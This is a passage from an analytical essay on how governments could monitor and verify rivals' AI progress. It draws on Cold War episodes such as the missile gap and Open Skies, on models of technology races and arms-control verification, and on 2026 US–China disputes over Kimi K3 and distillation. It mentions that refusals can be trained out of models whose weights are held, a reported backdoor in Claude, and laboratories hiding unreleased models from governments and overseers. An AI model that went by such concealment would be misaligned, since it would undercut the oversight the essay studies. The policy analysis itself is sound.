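Detecting an unexpected discovery depends largely on whether the monitor can tell that an ordinary-looking training run is using a new method. Chip records would show only that another large run had begun, so the monitor would have to wait for a test of the finished model. By then the laboratory could have made copies. Daley says that a system that detects a run only after its owner has trained and copied the model provides information but not warning.

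An acceleration in AI research is easier to detect because it should show up in several measures at once, including total compute, the share of research that AI does, and the results of successive tests. No single measure is accurate, but a government could reasonably take notice if all of them moved together. It might then have months to respond, unless research accelerated too fast for quarterly measurements to be useful.

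Testing a rival's AI models may give the longest warning of an attack that uses a capability the rival already has. If testers found that the rival's unreleased model could break into well-defended computer networks, the other government could start repairing its own networks that week. It would not learn from the tests whether the rival meant to attack.

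## Whether knowing more about a rival calms or alarms

Satellites, chip records and tests of models give a government evidence of what a rival can do and what it is doing now. But the government's fear depends at least as much on what it believes the rival intends.

A rival's capabilities limit what it can plan for the near future. A state with four missiles can't be planning to destroy every American bomber base tomorrow, but nobody can tell from that what it would do with four hundred. A rival's activity is ambiguous because the same work can serve opposite purposes. A laboratory that trains a model to find security flaws may be preparing to attack foreign networks or to repair its own, and it would use its chips just as heavily in either case.

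Intentions can also change. In the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, a discussion among historians, John Prados uses Boston's trains as an analogy. Nobody can say today what officials will decide about replacing the trains in ten years, even though anyone can count the ones running now.

### The missile gap

In 1957 American officials began to fear that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. They expected it to have several hundred by 1961, perhaps enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground, but it had only four that year.

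In the CIA historical study *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird blame the mistaken American belief in a missile gap on effective Soviet secrecy, Soviet boasts, poor American intelligence, biased analysis and real successes in Soviet missile tests. The Soviets had used this kind of deception before, at a 1955 air show where they flew the same bombers past foreign observers repeatedly and the observers counted them each time.

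According to Timothy Naftali, another historian at the JFK Library discussion, Soviet leaders bluffed because they knew they were behind and feared that the Americans would take advantage of it. Soviet records show that they were not seeking the ability to disarm the United States with a first strike, but American analysts had assumed that they were. The journalist Fred Kaplan says that CIA analysts who found few Soviet missiles were at first reluctant to believe it, because a country with so few could not have been seeking that ability.

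Satellite photographs settled the argument over the missile gap. According to the encyclopaedia article *Missile gap*, Roswell Gilpatric, the new deputy defence secretary and a strong believer in the gap, examined some of them himself in January 1961 and saw no launchers. Official estimates fell more slowly. A 1961 document, since released by the US State Department, gives a range from "a few" to 125 Soviet launchers and describes the official figure of 50 to 100 as probably too high. By September the official estimate was no more than 25.

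The pictures partly calmed Washington. Officials worried less about a Soviet attack and more about Soviet influence in poorer countries, but the United States still went on to build about 1,000 ICBMs. When Kennedy asked his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, why they had to buy so many, the answer was political. It was that the Soviets might start a major programme the next day and be ahead in four years, which no photograph could rule out.

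Knowing that a rival is weak can also tempt a government to attack it. According to The American Prospect, military and intelligence leaders briefed Kennedy in July 1961 on plans for a preemptive nuclear strike. Some apparently believed that by late 1963 the American lead in missiles might be large enough for a strike to succeed. No president ordered one, but Soviet leaders had some reason to fear an American attack.

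On 21 October 1961, Gilpatric said in a speech that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet attack as the Soviets could do by striking first. Time's *Our Real Strength* reports that Kennedy and the State Department had approved the text. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), Gilpatric said he had aimed the speech partly at the Soviet Union, which was disputing Western access to Berlin, and partly at America's allies. The history website Weapons and Warfare adds that American officials briefed the allies with pictures and were almost certain that Soviet spies would hear about it. Two days after the speech, the Soviet defence minister told a party congress in Moscow that the threat did not frighten the Soviet Union.

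Naftali thinks it did. Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had. The speech showed him that the Americans knew too, and that they were willing to say so publicly. According to Naftali, Khrushchev told his colleagues that the Americans would now use their military strength to scare others into concessions, as he had been doing himself. He decided to put pressure on the United States around the world in 1962, and Naftali believes the Cuban missile crisis was the result.

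This link is plausible but hard to prove. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba, which American-backed exiles had invaded in April 1961. Silence from Washington would also have been risky, because Khrushchev might have pushed harder over Berlin if he had thought his bluff was still working. Bird and Bird count the end of the bluff at the height of the Berlin crisis among the main benefits of better intelligence. Naftali's strongest point is that nobody in the records he has seen suggested delivering the message through the Kennedy brothers' private channel to Khrushchev.

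Schelling had already warned in a 1960 essay, *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), that the value of observation could change quickly. A "friendly warning satellite" might turn out a year later to be a targeting aid for a surprise attack. Whether to ban or encourage such satellites depended on which use would matter more. A country with only four ICBMs had obvious reason to worry about the targeting use.

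### Is a race safer if the racers know who is ahead?

Mathematical models of technology races separate the effects of information from those of the personalities involved. The danger in these models is an accident caused by haste, not an attack.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, x, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

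The table gives the results for two teams, where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability. The percentages come from putting two sets of values into the paper's formulas.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster if e = 1 and μ = 2 | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 and μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ ÷ 2e | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | x ÷ (1 + e) | 33% | 56% |
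| Everyone's | Δ ÷ e | 42% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak has less reason to take risks. When all capabilities are public, the risk depends on how close the race is. If e is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, it can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, because if it took any more precautions, its rival could overtake it by abandoning safety altogether. That leaves a 70% chance of disaster. A leader who is ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe.

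When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the largest risks. A weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. As μ grows, this becomes unlikely faster than a close race does. Public information is therefore more dangerous than private information when enmity is high and capability matters a lot. When both are low, as in the last column, it can be safer.

This model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, drop that assumption and let luck play a part. They consider two states, and the chance that a state with a lead of d in its score will win is

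1 ÷ (1 + exp(−md)),

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the one in "Racing to the Precipice".

Making capabilities public has two opposite effects. States that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are close cut corners to get ahead. The second effect is stronger in a very decisive race. When luck matters more, cutting corners raises the chance of winning by less, and states that know they are close become much more careful. States that can't see each other's capabilities change their behaviour less. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, private information becomes more dangerous than public information once m, the decisiveness of the race, falls below 6. It is still at least as safe for states to have no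 information, even about their own capabilities, as to have only private information.

Nobody has measured m for AI. It is probably higher when laboratories are scaling up a known method than when they are searching for a new one, because in scaling the laboratory with the most chips can expect to win. If so, publishing laboratories' capabilities would be more dangerous in a race to scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race becomes more dangerous if the loser's carelessness, not just the winner's, can cause a disaster, as seems likely with AI.

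Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples are mixed. Sputnik fits well because the Soviet launch was public, the United States was only four months behind, and a race began. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival raced to match it. The missile gap fits badly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Americans might not have built so many missiles if capabilities had been public. But by their own figures, the United States had 40 ICBMs in 1961, when it learned the truth about the gap, and over 1,000 by 1965. They also write that Soviet leaders knew the Soviet Union was ahead, whereas Naftali reads the Soviet records as showing that the leaders knew it was behind.

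### Learning that a rival is close

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. It topped coding rankings within a day, according to *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026). *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks".

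The first American reactions were mostly about how to race better. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, said K3 showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned against regulation. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy. The pressure for fewer restrictions resembles what Emery-Xu and colleagues predict when rivals find that they are close. But Sacks had opposed much AI regulation before K3, so the model may only have given him a new argument.

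Anyone could download K3, so outsiders had unusually good evidence of what it could do, but they disagreed about how Moonshot had made it. American officials alleged that the company had trained it on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who saw no evidence for this and pointed to the model's technical innovations. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also accused Moonshot of breaking export controls on Nvidia chips, according to the commentary *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026). How K3 was made matters for predicting China's next model. Washington could hope to slow K3's successor by cutting off access to American models and chips if K3 depended on them, but this would be much harder if K3 came mainly from Moonshot's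 own ideas.

The argument soon affected relations between the governments. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) described a debate about banning Chinese open models. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reported that the US treasury secretary had raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and that China's commerce ministry had accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism". Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, warned that such exchanges could undermine the AI dialogue the two presidents agreed to in May.

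This was far from a war scare. Begeek's *Moonshot AI fait trembler la Silicon Valley avec Kimi K3* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq fell about 1%, and noted that Moonshot itself ranked K3 behind the best American models. Secrecy might not have caused less alarm. If Moonshot had kept K3 to itself and an American spy had found it, officials in Washington would have had just as much reason to worry about the gap, and would also have had reason to wonder what else was hidden.

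### What an alarm does to a calm government

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is hiding a breakthrough. The government's monitoring system catches 60% of hidden breakthroughs and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is nothing to find. In 1,000 such situations, the results would look like this.

| | Alarm | Clean report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival is hiding a breakthrough | 60 | 40 | 100 |
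| Rival is hiding nothing | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

After a clean report, the chance of a hidden breakthrough is 40 ÷ 895, or 4.5%. After an alarm, it is 60 ÷ 105, or 57%. Weighted by how often each result occurs, the two still average 10%, so the monitoring system doesn't make the government less worried on average. The government usually ends up slightly calmer, but about one time in ten it ends up much more frightened.

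In Schelling's first example, a side attacks once it puts the other's chance of attacking above 50%. Suppose for illustration that a rival with a hidden breakthrough would certainly use it to attack. A government that put the chance of a hidden breakthrough at 10% would hold back if it had no monitoring system. With one, a clean report wouldn't change its decision, but an alarm would raise its estimate above 50% and lead it to attack, and in 45 of the 105 alarms the rival it attacked would be hiding nothing.

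Monitoring therefore reduces the chance of peace from 90% to 85.5%. With Schelling's payoffs, however, it slightly raises the monitoring government's expected payoff, from 0.85 to about 0.858, because the rival suffers most of the harm from false alarms. Each government could thus have a good reason to monitor the other even if doing so made war more likely.

The result would be the opposite for a government that was already very frightened. If its estimate started at 60%, it would attack without further evidence. The same monitoring system would give it a clean report 62% of the time, which would lower its estimate to 39% and lead it to wait. Observation is more likely to prevent a war when fear is already over the limit, and more likely to cause one when fear is well below it.

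If a second, independent test of the same quality followed the alarm and found nothing, the estimate would fall from 57% to 36%. Governments have good reason to agree on follow-up tests in advance, since one that has just had an alarm may not want to wait for negotiations.

The result also depends strongly on the assumption that a rival with a breakthrough would certainly use it to attack. If the government thought there was only a 50% chance of that, an alarm would put the risk of attack at 29%, well under the limit. The government would attack after an alarm only if it thought the chance was at least seven in eight. Even modest reassurance about the rival's intentions could therefore prevent a war that better detectors would not.

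### Showing restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They call such a use "trampling". A simple promise would do little to convince them, because an aggressive government would make the same promise while waiting to become strong enough to break it.

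Promises backed by reputation or money have a similar problem. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 10 from dominating its rival and lose 3 in reputation by breaking its word. It would break its word and still come out 7 ahead. To deter it, the penalty has to be at least as large as the gain, and the gain from world dominance might be enormous. Spending money now to show good faith doesn't solve this, because the money is gone whatever the government does later. An aggressive government would gladly spend it to avoid being attacked before it was ready.

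Patell and Guest see more promise in having a government put up something valuable that it gets back if it keeps its word. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Schelling noted in his 1960 essay that ancient despots who distrusted each other exchanged hostages, and the chips would serve much the same purpose. Patell and Guest admit that a government with overwhelming power might take the chips back by force, or might no longer need them.

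A more ambitious idea is to make trampling impossible, for example with AI systems that refuse to help with it. Delaney had suggested such rules. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply train the refusals away. The rival would also need evidence that the United States had no secret models without the rule. So reassurance about intentions still depends on the hardest kind of observation, showing that something doesn't exist.

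Some more ordinary measures also have flaws. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, but one earlier war powers bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by AI systems might not meet either condition. The Pentagon could promise closer oversight of secret weapons designed with AI, but rivals might infer from this that such weapons were on the way.

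Both kinds of measure also have to keep working after a change of government. A president who sincerely wants restraint can't guarantee that the next one will, and power may change a president's own aims. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem. They suggest that ongoing diplomacy would help because it lets a rival look for signs of change.

They accept that their proposals would probably not reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to exploit it. But real governments are less certain. If Chinese leaders saw a 50% chance that such an advantage was possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 50% chance that Washington would then use it against China, the combined risk would be 12.5%. Measures that halved only the last of these probabilities would cut the risk to about 6%. The reassurance might need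 to last only until China caught up.

Private companies make this harder. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing system built by the company DeepMind, as evidence of American state power. A pledge from Washington might therefore need to cover companies that Washington doesn't fully control.

Mazarr proposes a broader strategy, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". Besides the promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, it would include the best possible intelligence on the rival's progress, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and protection of the whole country against attacks and accidents involving AI. He makes protection the centrepiece because he thinks the main danger may be a growing series of separate threats, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen, rather than one sudden shift in power. He also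 thinks the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

Schelling's condition for peace, P < 1 − Qh, shows why protection could also help prevent a war. If surprise attacks are certain to work (Q = 1) and the prize h is 0.5, the limit on P is 0.5, and the 57% alarm leads to war. If both countries protect themselves well enough that only half of surprise attacks would work, the limit rises to 0.75, and both can wait after the same alarm, even if neither knows what the other intends.

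The strategy relies on Mazarr's expectation that AI will advance in many small steps. A sudden leap might overcome defences that had been adequate the month before. Parts of the strategy could also alarm the other side, since investing enough to avoid falling behind looks a lot like racing. Mazarr wants the United States to learn as much as possible about China's AI while hiding and dispersing its own. If China did the same, each country would be trying to find out what the other was hiding.

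Schelling's 1960 essay suggests a compromise. He thought two enemies might both welcome some secrecy and agree to give up certain kinds of surveillance so that each could hide its missiles on railway lines. The United States and China could similarly agree to test each other's best models but not to look for the computers that run each other's defences.

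## Open and closed societies: who gains from mutual transparency

If the United States and China agreed to test each other's best models under the same rules, one side might still learn much more than the other. Suppose a newspaper reader can find out 70 of the 100 facts that matter about one country's forces, but only 10 of the 100 about the other's. If inspectors then uncover half of what is still hidden on each side, the open country gives up 15 secrets and the closed country gives up 45. Asymmetric openness means that the side that has kept more secret loses more under equal rules of access.

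### Why Moscow valued its secrecy

Eisenhower's military advisers expected to learn more from Open Skies than the Soviets would, and Khrushchev, who refused the proposal, agreed that the Americans would gain more. His son Sergei writes in American Heritage's *The Cold War Through the Looking Glass* that Khrushchev did not object to the idea itself but feared American planes would discover how weak the Soviet Union was, which might tempt the United States into a preventive strike. By Sergei's figures, the Soviet Union had 426 nuclear warheads in 1956 and the United States had 10.8 times as many, or about 4,600.

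Khrushchev covered the gap by bluffing. The Soviets' secret, Sergei writes in American Heritage's *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*, "was that they had nothing to hide". On a visit to England that April, Khrushchev asked his hosts whether they knew how many warheads it would take to wipe out their island, then cheerfully told them. Such a bluff works only while nobody can count the weapons.

Sergei was defending his father many years later, but American analysts had reached a compatible view at the time. The online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) quotes a top secret American paper from 1963, which said that the Soviets' main concern about inspection was military. Inspectors travelling around the country might find targets and so help the United States destroy Soviet forces before they could be used. This mattered more to the side with fewer weapons. The Soviet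 Union had only four intercontinental missiles in 1961, so an enemy who learned where they were could have aimed at all of them.

The Soviet government described the problem fairly at the United Nations in 1959. Disarmament required inspectors, it said, but until disarmament was complete, a rival could use what they saw against the country they had visited. It proposed to increase inspection in stages as the weapons disappeared. Khrushchev took the same position with Kennedy's envoy John McCloy in July 1961, according to the summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961). Under this plan, Washington would have had to start disarming while it could still see very little. But the Soviets did not oppose inspection on principle, since they accepted it in 1959 in Antarctica, where it threatened none of their military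 secrets.

The Americans were also less open than their proposals suggested. Coe and Vaynman report that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, because it was confident Moscow would refuse. In 1984 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department and the intelligence agencies all opposed a plan to open every US government site to chemical weapons inspectors.

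Mutual transparency can still favor the closed side on some subjects. In 1951 the CIA estimated that the United States would gain more incidental information from inspections than the Soviets would, because Soviet society was so closed. But it thought the Soviets would "gain heavily" in atomic research, because their spies had found out little about current American work.

### The transparency–security trade-off

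Most arms races seem wasteful, because both sides could save money by agreeing to stop. Coe and Vaynman think rivals fail to agree because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating often also see things that would help in a war. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, is incomplete, because a state can prove that it is keeping an agreement by admitting enough inspectors.

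In their model, one state might secretly arm while the other watches. Each attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability τ. Let L be what the arming state loses if the deal ends in punishment, and G what it gains over that punishment if it succeeds. Leaving out the discount for future gains, the arming state will keep the deal if

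[λ + τ(1 − λ)]L ≥ λG − k.

The left-hand side is the expected loss of the deal's benefits, and the right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating. The benefits end if the state is caught, and also if it succeeds, because its new weapons then become visible.

Suppose L is 2, G is 8 and k is 0.1. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the watching state must detect at least 28% of failed attempts. If faster arming raises that chance to 20%, the watching state must detect at least 69%.

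The watching state must also prefer keeping the deal to attacking with what its inspectors have learned. Suppose the deal is worth 6 to it and an attack is worth 5 + 2τ, because more open monitoring reveals more targets. It will attack if τ is above 0.5. If the inspected sites contained fewer other secrets, an attack might be worth only 5 + τ, and the state would gain nothing by attacking even under perfect monitoring.

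| | Detection needed to stop cheating | Highest safe level | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow arming | 28% | 50% | Yes |
| Fast arming | 69% | 50% | No |
| Fast arming, few other secrets on site | 69% | 100% | Yes |

In the model, if monitoring revealed only cheating, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could make the monitoring as thorough as necessary.

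Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to learn of new ones in time without inspectors. A factory making airliners could quickly switch to bombers, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain resisted inspections, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty did not want to show the "bareness of the cupboard", especially to France, which relied on a British promise of help against Germany.

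In Iraq after 1991, the office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. Inspectors needed access to that office and to his palaces. Meanwhile, the United States was supporting plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

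The third case is the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. Washington first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised it could not accept them itself. The two sides settled on much narrower access, including a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked.

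The theory explains the contrast between ships and aircraft well. It explains the 1987 treaty less clearly, because Soviet politics changed along with the inspections. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were mainly protecting their own bureaucracy and incompetence. Vaynman's 2026 book gives such domestic changes a larger role in making arms control possible. The claim that inspectors could have fully satisfied Washington about Iraq is also hard to judge, since the main example of a thorough search came after the invasion. Coe and Vaynman say their three cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the arms races, not how much of them the trade-off caused.

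### Applying the trade-off to AI

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the trade-off would be mild for an agreement not to build superintelligence. They use two criteria from Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*: how easily observers can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. AI in general does poorly on both. An inspector can't easily tell a military language model from a civilian one, and would have to see nearly everything a country does to check every use of AI.

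Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the largest data centres and would not yet be embedded in other systems. A government could protect its other secrets by running military AI at separate sites. They also think monitoring could be far from perfect and still work, because racing is so dangerous that each state would hold back if it had modest confidence in the other.

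They illustrate this with a game in which both states get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table prints the 2 and the 0 the other way round, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did.) A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p should do the same if

10p ≥ 2p + (1 − p),

which means that p must be at least one in nine. But this depends heavily on how bad it is to win. If racing alone paid 9 instead of 2, p would have to be at least one half, and if it paid more than 10, a state would race even against a rival it trusted.

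The claim that a superintelligence project would stand out has held up less well. According to the paper itself, the agreement would be harder to monitor if better algorithms made training runs much smaller, or if developers could spread them across many sites. Kaplan's figures for 2026 suggest that training runs are already smaller than outsiders had assumed. The models that might lead to superintelligence also write software and answer customers' questions, so an inspector could not treat them as a separate military project. An agreement to reveal breakthroughs would be even harder to monitor than a ban, because inspectors would have to look for something that nobody had defined in advance.

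### Which side is the open one in AI?

The United States looks more open when judged by what its companies have to publish. They release system cards, which are reports on how a new model performed in tests of its abilities and dangers. Publicly traded companies must also file accounts and describe their main risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties in January 2027, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

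Chinese analysts can read whatever these rules make public, and China doesn't have to disclose anything in return. This weakens Washington's bargaining position, because the United States can't trade access to documents that Beijing already has. But the disclosure is limited. The rules don't require a company to explain its training methods, and SB 53 counts a model as "frontier" only if its training used more than 10^26 operations, which by Kaplan's figures excludes most of the 2026 Claude models. Alibaba also publishes accounts for its foreign shareholders, so this kind of openness isn't exclusively American.

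China looks more open if one considers finished models. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper point out in The Wire China that researchers anywhere can download an open-weight model and test it without having to trust its developer. The American government has tested DeepSeek's models this way. DeepSeek also published a paper explaining how it trained R1, the model that had surprised American policymakers. American companies release open-weight models too, but usually keep the weights of their best models private.

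Both countries are acting in their own interest. According to Loke and Casper, Chinese policymakers expect open models to speed up industrial modernisation and reduce the effect of American limits on chip exports. Weights also leave out a lot, including the training data, the failed experiments and the next model, which is why outsiders who could test Kimi K3 freely still disagreed about how Moonshot had made it.

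The American disclosures are probably more useful as warning of a breakthrough. Kaplan's curve and METR's report gave foreign readers some idea of the work inside a leading laboratory, including models it had not released. Open weights provide much better evidence, but only after the developer has finished the model and decided to share it. However, American companies chose what to reveal and could stop publishing the voluntary parts at any time.

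### What the leader and the follower are afraid of

An American laboratory could lose much of its lead if inspectors learned a new training method. A laboratory that is behind has less to lose, at least if the leader already knows its methods.

The follower has other reasons to refuse. If Washington had an accurate measurement of the gap, it would know which of its restrictions were working and where to tighten them. Inspectors who counted chips might also read their serial numbers and find out who had supplied them. Some Chinese companies have obtained chips by smuggling or through proxies, so an honest declaration could expose them to sanctions. If the gap were very large, Chinese leaders might fear, as Khrushchev did, that proof of weakness would invite an attack.

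Beijing, however, has less of a bluff to protect than Khrushchev had. Epoch AI has already published estimates of how far China is behind in computing power, and anyone can compare Chinese open-weight models with American ones. An inspection would probably newly expose only China's chip supply and unreleased work, so an agreement that left out suppliers might meet less resistance than its critics expect.

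### When access looks like theft

The dispute over distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, shows how quickly a rival's access to a model leads to accusations. In February 2026, according to Just Security, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House made a similar accusation in April.

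On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency went further in a joint advisory. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. CyberScoop quotes the agencies calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy for developing AI. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026) reported that they also told American developers to protect their work.

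China had rejected such charges before the advisory. Its embassy in Washington called the White House's accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar. The commerce ministry's complaint about double standards also came before the advisory.

Paganini (2026) points out in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* that distillation is a normal technique and that companies often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about permission and scale. Fake accounts would be good evidence that a company knew it was breaking the rules. It is much harder to show that distillation was the core of six companies' work, especially when some researchers credit K3's success to Moonshot's own technical ideas.

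Chinese institutions are also suspicious of American AI. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, writes that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. She criticises Washington for asking to discuss shared dangers while adding restrictions, and Beijing for asking for technical talks without publicly saying what it wants from them. She also wants Chinese and American scientists to have places to meet, perhaps online or in third countries, where they could disagree openly without risking their careers or future visas.

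An agreement on testing could reduce the suspicion by distinguishing testing from copying. A test of 10,000 questions, each asked five times, takes 50,000 exchanges, 1/320 of the number Anthropic alleged. The two governments could agree on a limit of about 50,000 exchanges and give testers official accounts, so that companies would not mistake their testing for copying. Even a small set of well-chosen answers can help train a model, so the developer might want to run the questions itself while inspectors watch.

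### Making the exchange fairer

Governments often insist on equal numbers of inspections because equality is easy to defend at home. An analysis in War on the Rocks suggests that assuming the numbers must be equal can hinder more creative agreements. But the two sides may disagree about which unequal quotas would be fair. In the example of the 100 facts, the closed country could propose that each side give up 15, which would favour the closed country because it began with more secrets. The open country could reply that both should end up equally visible, at 85 facts each, which would require the closed country to give up 75, five times as many as its rival.

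Compensation could make up some of the difference. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the watching state offers the other a better settlement and withdraws it if it catches the other cheating. The United States could offer China more AI chips in return for access, but it could not take them back. Renting China computing power in a third country would work better, because the supplier could switch it off. Either would help a competitor, so Congress might object. Xiao suggests the much smaller concession of not announcing new sanctions just before a dialogue.

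A test that returns only a yes or a no would share the best feature of the 1987 missile sensor. For example, the privacy-preserving checks that researchers have proposed for data centres could confirm that a model had failed an agreed test of hacking ability without revealing how the model worked. The number of questions would need a limit, because 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities.

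This would protect the leader's methods, but it could still expose how far behind the follower was. If inspectors asked whether a Chinese model had matched last year's best American one, a "no" would reveal the lag that Beijing wanted to hide. It would be safer to ask whether either side had reached a level well beyond both sides' current models, such as a model that could break into a nuclear command network. Two answers of "no" would reassure both governments and reveal little about which was ahead. The first "yes" would be alarming, so the governments would need to agree beforehand on how to respond.

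The two countries could also trade different kinds of access. Loke and Casper want to start with open-weight models, where a joint group of experts could agree on safety standards without entering anyone's laboratory. That is sensible, but those models are usually a few months behind the best closed ones, so agreeing on standards for them would give little warning of a breakthrough. In a more useful bargain, the United States might share test results from unreleased American models in return for a count of the chips in Chinese data centres. China would probably agree only if Washington promised not to punish anyone for chips that the inspectors found, and American companies would probably agree only if the testers never saw the training code.

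## Why a state or company would hide a breakthrough

A government could agree to share test results from its unreleased models and still leave out its best model. Whether it does depends on what it would gain from secrecy and what it would lose if caught. A company has a similar choice, but it may also want to hide a breakthrough from its own government.

### What secrecy would gain

A laboratory may hide a breakthrough to gain time to use it before anyone adapts. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI. If capabilities get ahead of safety, the firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits, and if the danger is great enough, both may hold back. Restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities stay hidden until release, because a firm that starts racing can build a lead until its rival sees the release and responds.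 The paper may understate the temptation to hide a breakthrough, because it assumes that a hidden capability earns nothing until release. A real laboratory can immediately use an unreleased AI model to help develop the next one.

A state may also hide a breakthrough to avoid a preventive attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, so Syria had good reason to build its own in secret. Israel discovered the project in 2007 and bombed it too. Rivals have years to find a reactor while it is being built, but an AI breakthrough might need hiding for only a few weeks, which makes secrecy more likely to work.

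Israel also hid a capability. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram, 2020) reports that Israel disabled Syria's air defences with a cyberattack that Syria probably didn't know Israel could carry out. If Syria had known, it could have looked for the weakness and repaired it. A state or company would have a similar reason to hide an AI model that had found flaws in a rival's military networks, because the discoveries would lose their value once the rival fixed the flaws.

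Fear of theft is another motive. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) lists the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets among the most common events in all its exercises. The risk of theft is a stronger reason to hide how a breakthrough works than to hide that it exists, though knowing that something is possible can also help a competitor. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how the model was trained, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. DeepSeek may have been close already, but it at least knew that the approach could work.

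Companies may also want to avoid regulation or public panic. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that staff at both companies were worried about releasing some internal models. A company that announced such a model could face demands to stop work on it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) adds that if a company revealed a large shift of compute towards internal use, its competitors might speed up their own research. A company can therefore convince itself that staying silent is responsible.

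### When states reveal secret weapons

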